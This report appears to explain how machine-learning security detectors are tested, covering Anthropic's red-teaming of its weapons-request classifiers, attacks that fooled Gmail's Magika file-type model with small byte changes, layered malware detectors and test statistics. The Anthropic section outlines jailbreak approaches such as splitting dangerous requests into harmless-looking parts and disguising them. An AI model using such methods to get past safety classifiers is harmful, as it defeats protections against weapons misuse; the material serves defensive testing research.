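The participants' average here is almost the same as GPT-3.5's because the published averages give more weight to tasks with more errors. The question task had the most errors, and several participants had misunderstood it. In one of its four tests, the participants' examples increased the number of errors. They did much better than GPT-3.5 on the task they found most natural. One participant realised that an altered date now looked like a reference to a Bible verse, which GPT-3.5 had missed.

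So GPT-3.5's clearest advantages were its price and consistency. Language models have improved greatly since and would probably do better in a repeat of the study, but people who know the subject might also do better than these participants did. A program had already found the errors, so the experiment compares people and a language model on only part of a search, which is explaining errors and building on them.

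### Red teaming at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a detector to screen traffic to its Claude language models for requests that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of this detector and the people who attacked them.

The first version had one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Further testing revealed attacks whose parts seemed harmless separately and were clearly dangerous only when read together. The second version therefore judges an answer in the context of the prompt. The third saves money by sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The production version first checks conversations with a classifier that needs very little computation and reuses the protected model's internal calculations.

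Red teamers received eight questions about such weapons and tried to find one way of asking that would get answers to all of them. Anthropic paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the resulting answers each scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. Language models did the scoring.

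| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The production version looks best, but the vulnerability counts are small. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage version, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions after testing the second version.

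Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red teaming alongside synthetic tests, which run automatically on a prepared set of cases. Synthetic tests are fast enough to guide daily development, but developers who rely on them alone may overfit the detector to a limited set of cases. Development and human red teaming also exposed faults in the software around the classifiers, which testing a classifier in isolation would not have revealed. Some of these faults let attackers through however good the classifiers were.

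This advice is based on experience, since the paper gives no count of the vulnerabilities that synthetic tests would have missed. The two kinds of test also overlap. The researchers compared designs on a fixed set of about 7,000 harmful conversations from earlier human red teamers, so the automated test reused what people had found.

The strongest attacks in the paper came from people who used programs. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single method that got all eight questions past the two-stage version and drew answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find such universal methods, but Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

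Getting past the detector did not always help the attacker much. To estimate how much disguising a request worsens the model's answers, the researchers applied two of the attacks to difficult science questions unrelated to weapons. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. In a count of evasions, both attacks would appear equally serious.

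### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The competition's most successful entrants mostly did without gradient searches, although these are prominent in research on evasion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues analysed submissions to the 2021 phishing track and argued more broadly that research on evasion has drifted away from practice. Anderson and co-author Fabio Pierazzi had both developed automated searches themselves. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify any attacker who used gradients to build a real attack. The simple image edits in the phishing study that NIST cites are consistent with this finding.

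*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that developers of detectors that watch network traffic for intruders may be preparing for the wrong attacks if they test only with gradient searches. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's weights, and its owner does not let them submit queries, so the most practical attacks are simple changes that an intruder makes blindly. Most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources, and the paper considers them not worth it in this field.

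However, a lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the analysts in the phishing study saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, and an altered file does not usually show how its maker arrived at it.

Defenders of automated search also reply that gradients only speed up the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail, assumes that an attacker without gradients would use much the same procedure but try random changes and keep the best. Such an attacker would need more attempts to find the same weaknesses. The assumption is plausible for Android malware, since random additions alone got most files past the detectors in the REPLICANT experiments.

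Another reply is that the test is meant to measure the worst case. If a search with full access to a detector tries every promising combination of a set of changes and finds no miss, an attacker who has less access and uses the same changes should find none either. This reasoning does not depend on knowing attackers' habits, which may change once a better tool becomes available.

Finding blind spots with a program requires a thorough search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and broke seven of them. Some defences had made the gradients useless to a standard search but had not removed the misses, so a better search found them.

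The result also applies only to the changes the search was allowed to make, and the competition shows why this weakens the worst-case argument. Kaspersky's gradient search altered a few groups of features, and the 2020 genetic search added harmless content. Even a complete search of either kind would have revealed nothing about the disguises that won the competition. The worst case that developers describe is the worst only among the changes somebody listed, so people are still needed to extend the list.

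Automated tests can also overestimate how well attacks work. Published studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but when *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on image classifiers that companies offer as online services, the attacks worked less well. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier tests.

How much the dispute matters to a developer depends on the harm a missed attack could do. A company that loses a little money to each phishing page should put most of its effort into the simple tricks that criminals already use. If a detector is meant to block help with weapons, a single successful attack could do serious harm, so its developer has reason to test for attacks that nobody has been seen using.

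### People and programs compared

| | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per error | High in wages but sometimes very low in queries, as with the 320 that won the 2021 phishing track | Low once someone has built the search, though it may need many queries; GPT-3.5's explanations and examples cost about 4% as much as people's |
| Breadth | A few ideas, which people then apply to many inputs | Thousands of combinations, all from a fixed list of changes |
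| Novelty | Higher, because people can switch to a new kind of change when one fails | Lower for searches over a fixed list; language models can propose new weaknesses, but GPT-3.5 missed some that people noticed |
| Severity | People can aim at the worst outcomes if the rewards favour them, as Anthropic's did | The search pursues whatever its score measures, which may be evasion alone |
| Repeatability | Poor, since results depend on who takes part and what they earn | Good, since a developer can run the same search on every new version |
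| Trust in labels | Good if separate judges check the results, but people can misunderstand a task, as some of Lippmann and colleagues' participants did | Only as good as the automatic check, which in 2020 accepted files that crashed |

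## Does a weakness in one model defeat the whole product?

Most of the searches described so far targeted a single detector. Commercial products usually combine several models with ordinary software, so one component may catch a file that another has missed. But the combination can also add weaknesses, because some components decide which checks a file receives. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind presented in October 2025, examines one such component in Gmail.

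### The model that sorts Gmail's attachments

By 2019, Gmail was scanning more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to Bursztein's 2023 Google talk, *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail checks files in three stages. It first compares each file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If none matches, a model identifies the type of file, such as a PDF or a spreadsheet. Gmail then sends it to one or more scanners that specialise in malware in that type of file.

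A file's name is a poor guide to its type, because the sender chooses the name. One of the tools Gmail uses instead is Magika, a small neural network that Google has released to the public. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained it on 24 million files to recognise 113 types. It takes about six milliseconds per file and uses only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. On 1.2 million test files, its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses for each type, was 99%, compared with 88% for the best older tool.

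Magika's developers did not design it to detect malware or withstand attack. They warned that someone could alter a file so that Magika misidentified it, and that preventing this would take significant work. Their own test could not measure this problem because they took the files from the code-sharing site GitHub and from VirusTotal, and left out every VirusTotal file that any antivirus scanner had flagged. They excluded those files because malicious files are more likely to disguise their type.

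Gmail adopted Magika because it was better at sorting ordinary files. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that several million files a day reach scanners for Microsoft Office documents only because of Magika. But a malicious document could escape those scanners if Magika took it for something else. By Bursztein's figures for 2021, 36% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected were caught only by its specialised AI scanner. Other scanners caught the remaining 64%, so a misrouted document would still have faced some effective checks.

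### How few bytes it took

Gmail used the same weights that Google had published, so the researchers had white-box access to the model. They took 1,130 files from Magika's test set, ten of each type. They then adapted a gradient search, which others had developed for attacking language models, to change individual bytes of a file.

At first the search could change any byte, even if that broke the file. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. Five bytes are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes, but about 0.3% of the bytes Magika uses.

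The researchers then required each file to remain valid in its format. They tested seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF (the format of Linux programs). The search could change only bytes that do not affect how the file works. It now had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with no limit on the number of bytes it reached 100%.

These figures measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, not how often malware would reach an inbox. Magika's test set consists largely of harmless files, and the researchers confirmed surviving malicious behaviour only for the files in a later demonstration. An error may also be harmless, because a Word document misidentified as a spreadsheet might still go to an Office scanner. If the seven-format test used only the ten files of each type in the set, its 90% figure is based on 70 files.

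For malware that Gmail would catch if it identified the type correctly, the share that gets through is

share past the signatures × share misrouted × share that the remaining scanners miss,

where each share counts only files that got past the step before. Suppose that all the malware is too new for the signatures, that Magika misroutes 90% of it, and that the remaining scanners miss 36%, as Bursztein's figures for Office documents suggest. About 32% of the malware would then get through (0.9 × 0.36). An attacker can do better by choosing the malware carefully. If only the specialised scanner can recognise it, the last share rises to 100% and the total to 90%.

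### Why more substitutes help an attacker

An obvious fix is to keep the weights of Gmail's model private, so that an attacker must use a substitute. The researchers tested this by training models of the same design on similar data, each with a different random start. Files with 10 bytes changed to fool one substitute also fooled the target 35% of the time. With direct access to Magika's weights, changing 10 bytes had been enough for nearly every file.

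Files built to fool several substitutes at once succeeded more often, and with enough substitutes the success rate approached the white-box rate. An invented example shows why. Suppose the search can make one of two changes to a file. Change A lowers the score for the correct type by 3 points on the first substitute, because of a quirk in that model's training, and has no effect on any other model. Change B lowers the score by 2 points on every model, because they all learned the same pattern from similar data. A search that uses only the first substitute will choose A, which fails against Gmail's model. With four substitutes, A lowers the average score by 0.75 points and B lowers it by 2, so the search will choose B, which also works against Gmail's model.

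In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give a more formal account. They show that an attack transfers better when the target's score reacts sharply to small changes and when the gradients of the substitute and the target agree closely. It transfers worse when the substitute is irregular, because the search then tends to end at a quirk of that model. Their experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported this analysis. They add that inputs a model gets wrong with high confidence transfer better than inputs that barely cross the threshold.

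Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of numbers, using up to 64 substitutes for image classifiers. They compare the substitutes to training data. An image altered to fool many models is more likely to fool a new one, just as a model trained on many examples is more likely to be right about a new example. Their results fit the formula

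success rate = α log *T* + *C*,

where *T* is the number of substitutes and α and *C* depend on the target and the task. Each doubling of *T* therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 substitutes to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The formula has to fail at some point, since no rate can exceed 100%, and nobody has shown that it holds for malware.

Altered malware may transfer between models less well than altered images. Salman, Zhao and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. The Gmail researchers' substitute models were much closer to their target, because anyone could copy Magika's published design and training method. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found a similar danger in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models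 Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), where a company releases a small version of a model for phones and runs a larger version on its servers. Inputs built against the small version fooled the large one in up to 100% of cases.

### The defence that Gmail adopted

The researchers looked for a way to make Gmail's private model differ from the public one without reducing its performance. They rejected five methods and deployed a sixth.

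| Method | Result against an attacker with substitutes | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a new random start | 35% success at 10 bytes with one substitute; close to the white-box rate with many | Little or none |
| Change the model's design | Lower success with one substitute; higher with many varied ones | Little or none |
| Use different parts of the file | Much lower success with one substitute; above 90% with a large set | Little or none |
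| Adversarial training | Good resistance to small changes; near-100% success for changes larger than those in training | Falls from 99% to 97% or below 90%, depending on the strength of training |
| Similarity unpairing | Lower success at first; higher as the attacker trains more substitutes | Little or none |
| Scramble the input with a secret key (deployed) | 20% success at 50 bytes with 512 substitutes | Small for one round of scrambling, large for more |

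Adversarial training adds altered files with their correct labels to the training data. Training against changes of 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. For a service of Gmail's size, even a small drop affects millions of users. Similarity unpairing, from Hong and colleagues, retrains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. The attacker can respond by applying the same procedure to new substitutes.

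The third method failed for a similar reason. Gmail could have kept secret which 1,536 bytes its model uses, but the number of sensible choices is limited. An attacker could train substitute models on thousands of them, or send test files to narrow them down first.

The deployed defence allows far more possibilities. A program scrambles the file's bytes in blocks of 16 with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell how a change to the file will alter the model's input, and a substitute model trained with another key is a poor guide. Full encryption repeats the scrambling many times and would hide the patterns the model needs, so the researchers stopped at one round. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

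The test of the defence assumed an attacker who knows the model's design, the training method and the scrambling procedure, and who has similar data and enough computing power to train 512 substitute models. The attacker does not know the private weights, the exact training data or the key. Under these conditions, changing 50 bytes fooled the private model 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes some errors.

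The 20% does not cover an attacker who refines each file by querying Gmail's model, or one who steals its weights and key, and the researchers say either could still succeed. An attacker also need not stop at 50 bytes. The researchers point out that most common formats leave room to change more than 1,000, and that an attacker has no particular reason to change as few as possible. The number of bytes is useful for comparing defences but is a poor measure of how much work an attack would take. An attacker can also send many different files, and if each had an independent 20% chance, ten files would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The chances are probably not independent, but a low success rate per file does not mean the overall risk is low.

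### One malicious file through Gmail

Before Gmail adopted the defence, the researchers tried the attack on the whole service, with the Gmail team's permission and using only their own accounts. They altered one malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF, and Gmail delivered it.

The researchers chose test conditions that made this possible. They used a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so the signature stage was unlikely to stop it. Gmail also has other rules that can block an attachment or choose its scanner regardless of Magika's output, and the researchers set up the test so that those rules would not interfere. They acknowledge that this setup could make a recipient's computer less likely to open the file normally, though it did open on the system they tried.

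The demonstration shows that a malicious file could pass through Gmail with Magika misidentifying it. One file cannot establish a success rate, especially one chosen for the purpose. The paper also doesn't report sending the same PDF through Gmail under the same conditions without the changes aimed at Magika. Gmail's scanners might have missed that version too, so it is unclear how much the misidentification contributed.

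### Accuracy, cost and robustness in a Windows detector

Gmail's design follows a common pattern in which a lightweight component decides whether a file gets a compute-intensive check. Companies keep the details of their products secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a detector of this kind from public components and tested it as a whole (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026).

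The OBELISK detector has three layers. The first compares a file with 236 signatures and a list of known harmless programs. The second is a model that scores the file without running it. The third runs the file in an emulator that imitates Windows, and another model judges the recorded behaviour. The emulator takes about eight seconds per file, while the first two layers take a fraction of a second.

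The standard version sends a file to the emulator unless the first two layers identify it as malicious or known to be harmless. Most harmless software therefore goes to the emulator, and the average time is at least four seconds per file. In the faster versions, the second layer can also clear files. It passes a file as harmless if its score is at most a cut-off δ, flags it if the score is at least 1 − δ, and sends the rest to the emulator. Some versions also save training time by training each layer only on files that earlier layers cannot settle. Ponte and colleagues tested 37 configurations, including twelve values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.037.

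With no attacker, these savings reduce accuracy only slightly. The configuration that was fastest to train still detected about 96% of malware while flagging about 1% of harmless files, although its third-layer model was trained on only 3,373 emulator reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version.

The researchers then took 700 malware files and used a genetic search to add content that would lower the files' scores. In the four versions of this test, the attacker knew nothing about the detector, knew its signatures, knew its second-layer model, or knew both. The researchers counted a file as missed if any attack in a version got it past the detector.

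| Configuration | Time per file | Training time | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least 4 seconds | At least 100 hours | Best in almost every test |
| Skips the emulator for confident scores (δ = 0.003), full training data | About a tenth of the standard | At least 100 hours | Close to the standard |
| Same cut-off, reduced training data | About a tenth of the standard | Much shorter | On average less than 10% below the standard |
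| Higher cut-off (δ = 0.037), reduced training data | Among the fastest | Shortest | Weak |

The last configuration is weak because its high cut-off can let an attacker succeed by fooling only one model. Suppose a search lowers a malicious file's score to 0.02. With δ at 0.003, the file still goes to the emulator, but with δ at 0.037, the detector passes it immediately. In this configuration, the third layer also stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the first two, because it had trained on so few reports.

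The signatures were the strongest defence, but only while they were secret. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, even if the attacker had a copy of the second-layer model. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them, the share fell to about 25%. The secret signatures worked well partly because the harmless software that the search added sometimes contained a pattern on the signature list. A test of the second-layer model alone would have counted those files as successful evasions.

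However, the signatures may have had an unusual advantage. The malware dated from 2022, and Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in April 2025, so the people who wrote them had about three years to study similar files. Signatures would probably stop a smaller share of new malware.

The tests also favored the detector because no attack tried to fool the emulator or adjusted its files based on the whole system's verdict. Ponte and colleagues knew of no stable public tools for attacking the emulator, and they left out searches against the whole system because those would take too long. If every query reached the emulator, a 500-query search would take more than an hour per file, or about 33 days for 700 files tested one after another.

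### What to test besides the model

A test of a single model counts the inputs it gets wrong. To test a product, the tester also has to submit those inputs to the whole system, with the settings customers use, and count how many get through and still do harm. The tester needs to submit the original of each altered file under the same conditions to see whether the alteration made the difference.

Testers should attack every model that affects which checks a file receives, even if nobody thinks of it as a detector. Gmail's developers could have tested each malware scanner thoroughly without learning anything about Magika. Testers also need to decide what an attacker could know about each component, then test the components in combination. In the Windows study, an attacker who knew only the second-layer model did not get past the signatures, but one who knew both could use a search to evade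 both.

It helps to record which layer stopped each file. If the signatures stop most attacks, a high overall detection rate may depend on keeping them secret, and the tester should repeat the test as if the signatures had leaked. Layers may also miss the same files. Two layers that each miss 10% of malware would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but up to 10% if their errors overlapped.

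Some failures occur between the models. For instance, an emulator may crash on a file, and the product must then either pass the file or block it. Ponte and colleagues excluded such files from their test, but they cite an earlier study of a layered detector, *SLIFER* (2024), as showing that passing the files lowers the detection rate and blocking them causes false alarms. Anthropic's red teamers also found faults in the software around its classifiers that testing a classifier alone would not have revealed.

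A product-level test should measure time as well as detection. Altered files slowed OBELISK even when it caught them, because they were larger and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload a detector this way.

Each trial of a whole product is slow, so testers will still need to search for weaknesses in single models first. They can then run the files that evade a model through the whole product. They should also include a sample of the files the model flags, because some of those may never reach that model inside the product.

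## How much testing is enough before release?

A developer who has searched for errors by hand and by program, and has run the results through the whole product, still has to decide when to stop testing. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often the detector misses inputs like those tested; it can't show that the detector has no blind spots. The developer has to judge whether that limit is low enough, given the harm a miss would do.

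### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 phishing emails at random from all the phishing that a filter will face, and the filter catches every one. The filter may be perfect, or it may have a small miss rate *p* and the tester may have been lucky. If the filter misses each email with probability *p*, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

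(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the filter misses none of *n* test emails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 emails. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recounts that the statistician Hanley presented the rule to doctors in 1983, for cases where no patient had yet suffered a complication. *A Look at the Rule of Three* examines how well it holds in small samples. After ten tests with no misses, for example, the rule gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%. If the filter misses one email, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 emails.

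The bound has 95% confidence because a filter with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would get through the test without a miss at most 5% of the time. That doesn't make 0.1% the likely miss rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. They prefer to start from what is already known, such as the miss rates of earlier versions, and update it with the test result. A tester who first treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate the rate at about 0.03% after 3,000 tests without a miss, a third of the bound. Another common "neutral" starting point gives half that estimate. Because the result depends this much on the starting point, a tester who has real knowledge of the likely miss rate should start from that knowledge.

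*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds exaggerates the risk further. Suppose the 3,000 emails consist of 300 each of ten equally common kinds. The bound for each kind is 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% bound for all the emails together. But a tester worried about one particular kind has to use the 1% bound, because only 300 of the emails are of that kind.

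A test may contain no examples of a rare kind of input. If a blind spot covers one phishing email in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 phishing emails will contain no example of it about 74% of the time. The filter could then miss every such email, and the test would not show it.

Lower bounds require many more tests. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 tests on harmful inputs without a miss, and if only 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, the tester would have to label about 30 million random inputs to find that many. Testers therefore usually rely on harmful inputs that someone has already collected, which may differ from those the detector will receive. Many may also be near-copies of each other. If 3,000 emails come from 30 templates and the filter treats all emails from a template alike, the tester has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 10%.

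### Why the bound fails against an attacker

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, states that the rule assumes independent trials with a constant probability of a miss. Someone who chooses the inputs breaks this assumption. The filter whose blind spot covers one phishing email in 10,000 misses 0.01% of ordinary phishing, but once an attacker discovers the blind spot and sends only emails of that kind, it misses all of them. The filter has not changed, and the earlier test was correct about the emails it sampled.

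An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can still keep trying. If the true miss rate is 3/*n*, then *n* independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So 3,000 clean tests don't rule out a miss rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting something through in 3,000 attempts.

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffman (2021) writes that attackers can probe a detector constantly and, with enough tries, are likely to evade even a very accurate one. They also learn from one another, so an attacker may start with a method that has already worked elsewhere.

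The rule of three is still useful for reporting the outcome of a search. Suppose a tester picks 300 malware files at random, runs a search with a limit of 1,000 queries on each, and finds no valid version that gets past the detector. She can then say with 95% confidence that this search, with the same query limit, would succeed on less than 1% of such files. The figure doesn't apply to a different search or a higher limit.

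### Estimating what the search has not yet found

Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that practitioners want to know what a fuzzing campaign proves if it finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces one answer to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who devised a way to estimate the probability of something that had not yet happened during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

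Suppose a team has found 60 errors and sorted them into groups by cause, and 12 of the errors are the only members of their groups. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next error will belong to a new group is

groups seen exactly once / errors found = 12 / 60 = 20%.

The reason is that 12 of the 60 errors, or one in five, are the only ones in their groups. Each of these would have revealed a new group if the other 59 had been found first, so the next error from the same search should reveal a new group about as often. If only three errors were alone in their groups, the estimate would be 5%.

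The 20% is a share of errors, not of inputs. If the team needed 6,000 queries to find its 60 errors, the chance that the next query reveals a new group is about 12 / 6,000, or 0.2%. The team can expect to need about 500 more queries to find a new group, and it can decide whether finding one is worth running that many.

The estimate also doesn't give the number of groups still to find, because the remaining 20% could consist of a few large groups or many tiny ones. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and they estimate the minimum number still unseen with a formula by Anne Chao, which divides the square of the number of groups seen once by twice the number seen twice. If six groups had appeared exactly twice, the team should expect at least 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 more groups.

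*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for species of program behaviour. This approach helps even when fuzzing has found no bugs, because the tester can count the parts of the program that the inputs have reached. According to *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026), the chance that the next input reveals a bug is at most the chance that it reaches new code. Slides from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy therefore suggest stopping when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a chosen level, such as one in a million. Earlier estimates are flawed, according to the slides, because they assume that parts of a program are independent, when some can run only if others have run first.

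A detector has no obvious equivalent of program code to count, so testers must group the errors themselves, and the estimate depends on how they do it. All further errors will seem new if every error gets its own group, and none will if all errors go into one group. Testers should therefore settle the grouping rule before they look at the results.

The errors must also resemble a random sample of those the search can find. Twenty pages from one hateful forum would add twenty errors but only one group, making the search look more complete than it was. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit algorithm can have a similar effect.

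Even a sound estimate applies only to the search that produced the errors. In the 2020 malware contest, a search that only added harmless content could have run until every new error it found belonged to a known group, without producing the disguised code that won.

### Evasion rate against budget

A single evasion rate can be misleading because it depends on how long the search ran. For example, with hypothetical detector A, each query about any malware file has a 0.1% chance of finding a version that evades detection. With hypothetical detector B, the search succeeds almost immediately on 5% of files and can never succeed on the rest.

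| Queries per file | Evasion rate, detector A | Evasion rate, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 5% |

A tester will prefer A after ten queries and B after 1,000, and both measurements are correct. A developer who sees the whole curve can choose according to how many attempts an attacker will have. That number may be small if the product blocks an account after several suspicious files, and very large if the attacker can buy a copy and test it at home.

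Queries are only one kind of budget. For Gmail's file-type model, the researchers counted changed bytes, and the 20% success rate at 50 bytes is one point on that curve. For red teams, the budget may be hours of work or money. Testers should state with the curve which budget they used, which changes the search could make and how they checked that altered inputs were still harmful. They should also plot a random search for comparison.

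A curve that levels off is encouraging, but it may mean either that the remaining files have no version that passes or that such versions exist and the search can't find them. *Obfuscated Gradients* broke seven defences that had survived weaker searches, so a tester should try a different kind of search before concluding that the detector has stopped failing.

### Testing on data from after training

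Developers often divide their data at random into a training set and a test set. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common version, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This gives a fair estimate of performance if future inputs resemble past ones. But malware changes, and much of it belongs to families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of the same family in both sets, so the detector trains on relatives of the test files, including some that appeared later than the test files did.

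Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmful and harmless files in each part of the test must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in actual use.

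Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. For the time-ordered test, both studies trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the later years. The scores are F1, which combines recall (the share of malware that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware).

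| Detector | Period | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin (a neural network with Drebin's features) | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Time may not explain the whole difference. The detectors trained on nine-tenths of the data from all years in the random split, but on only one year's data in the time-ordered test. The smaller training set alone would probably have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

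The second condition guards against a detector that learns to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can do well by looking for recent Android functions that the malware couldn't have used. Mismatched periods raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the first study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended study, so the direction of the error is unpredictable.

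The third condition matters because precision depends on the mix of files. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malware and 10% of harmless files. In a test of 1,000 files with 10% malware, it flags 90 malicious and 90 harmless files, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.64. If the test has 90% malware instead, it flags 810 malicious and 10 harmless files, and its F1 is 0.94. The effect on MaMaDroid was larger. After training on data with 90% malware, its F1 was 0.96 on a time-ordered test with 90% malware and 0.30 on one with 10%. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, so a developer should report those two separately.

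To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the score for each month and then the area under the resulting curve, which they call Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT = average over neighbouring months of (score in one month + score in the next) / 2

With monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the averages for each pair of consecutive months are 0.7 and 0.5, and the AUT is the average of those two, 0.6. Over two years, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 in the original papers, at up to 0.99, but that came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Over the four years that Kan and colleagues tested, the neural network, DeepDrebin, no longer led, with an AUT of 0.49 compared with 0.50 for Drebin.

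A four-year average also hides large changes in performance. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.14 in the last three. A firm that retrains its detector every month should care mostly about the first figure. The best test period before release is as long as the new version will probably stay in service, plus some allowance for delays.

In time-ordered tests, the newest files are the most relevant but have the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. They also left out apps that one to three antivirus scanners had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew from, because the right label was unclear. A deployed detector has to judge those apps too, and will probably do worse on them.

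### Malware that every scanner missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a test collection that includes both ordinary malware and malware that got past antivirus products. It covers 3,238,315 files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, in six formats including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and those from the next 12 weeks form an ordinary test set of 606,000 files, half of them malicious.

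The researchers trained a standard detector without tuning it. At a threshold where it flagged 1% of the harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set. At these rates, it missed about 16,700 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms.

A separate "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products detected at first. When the products rescanned them at least 30 days later, enough flagged them for the researchers to label them malicious. Joyce and colleagues combined these files with the harmless files from the ordinary test set and reported two summary scores, but not the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

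| Measure | Ordinary test set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.9969 | 0.9542 |
| PR AUC | 0.9971 | 0.5722 |

PR AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Part of its sharp fall comes from the lower proportion of malware in the challenge test, which is only 2%, compared with half in the ordinary test set. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.02 on the challenge test and 0.5 on the ordinary one.

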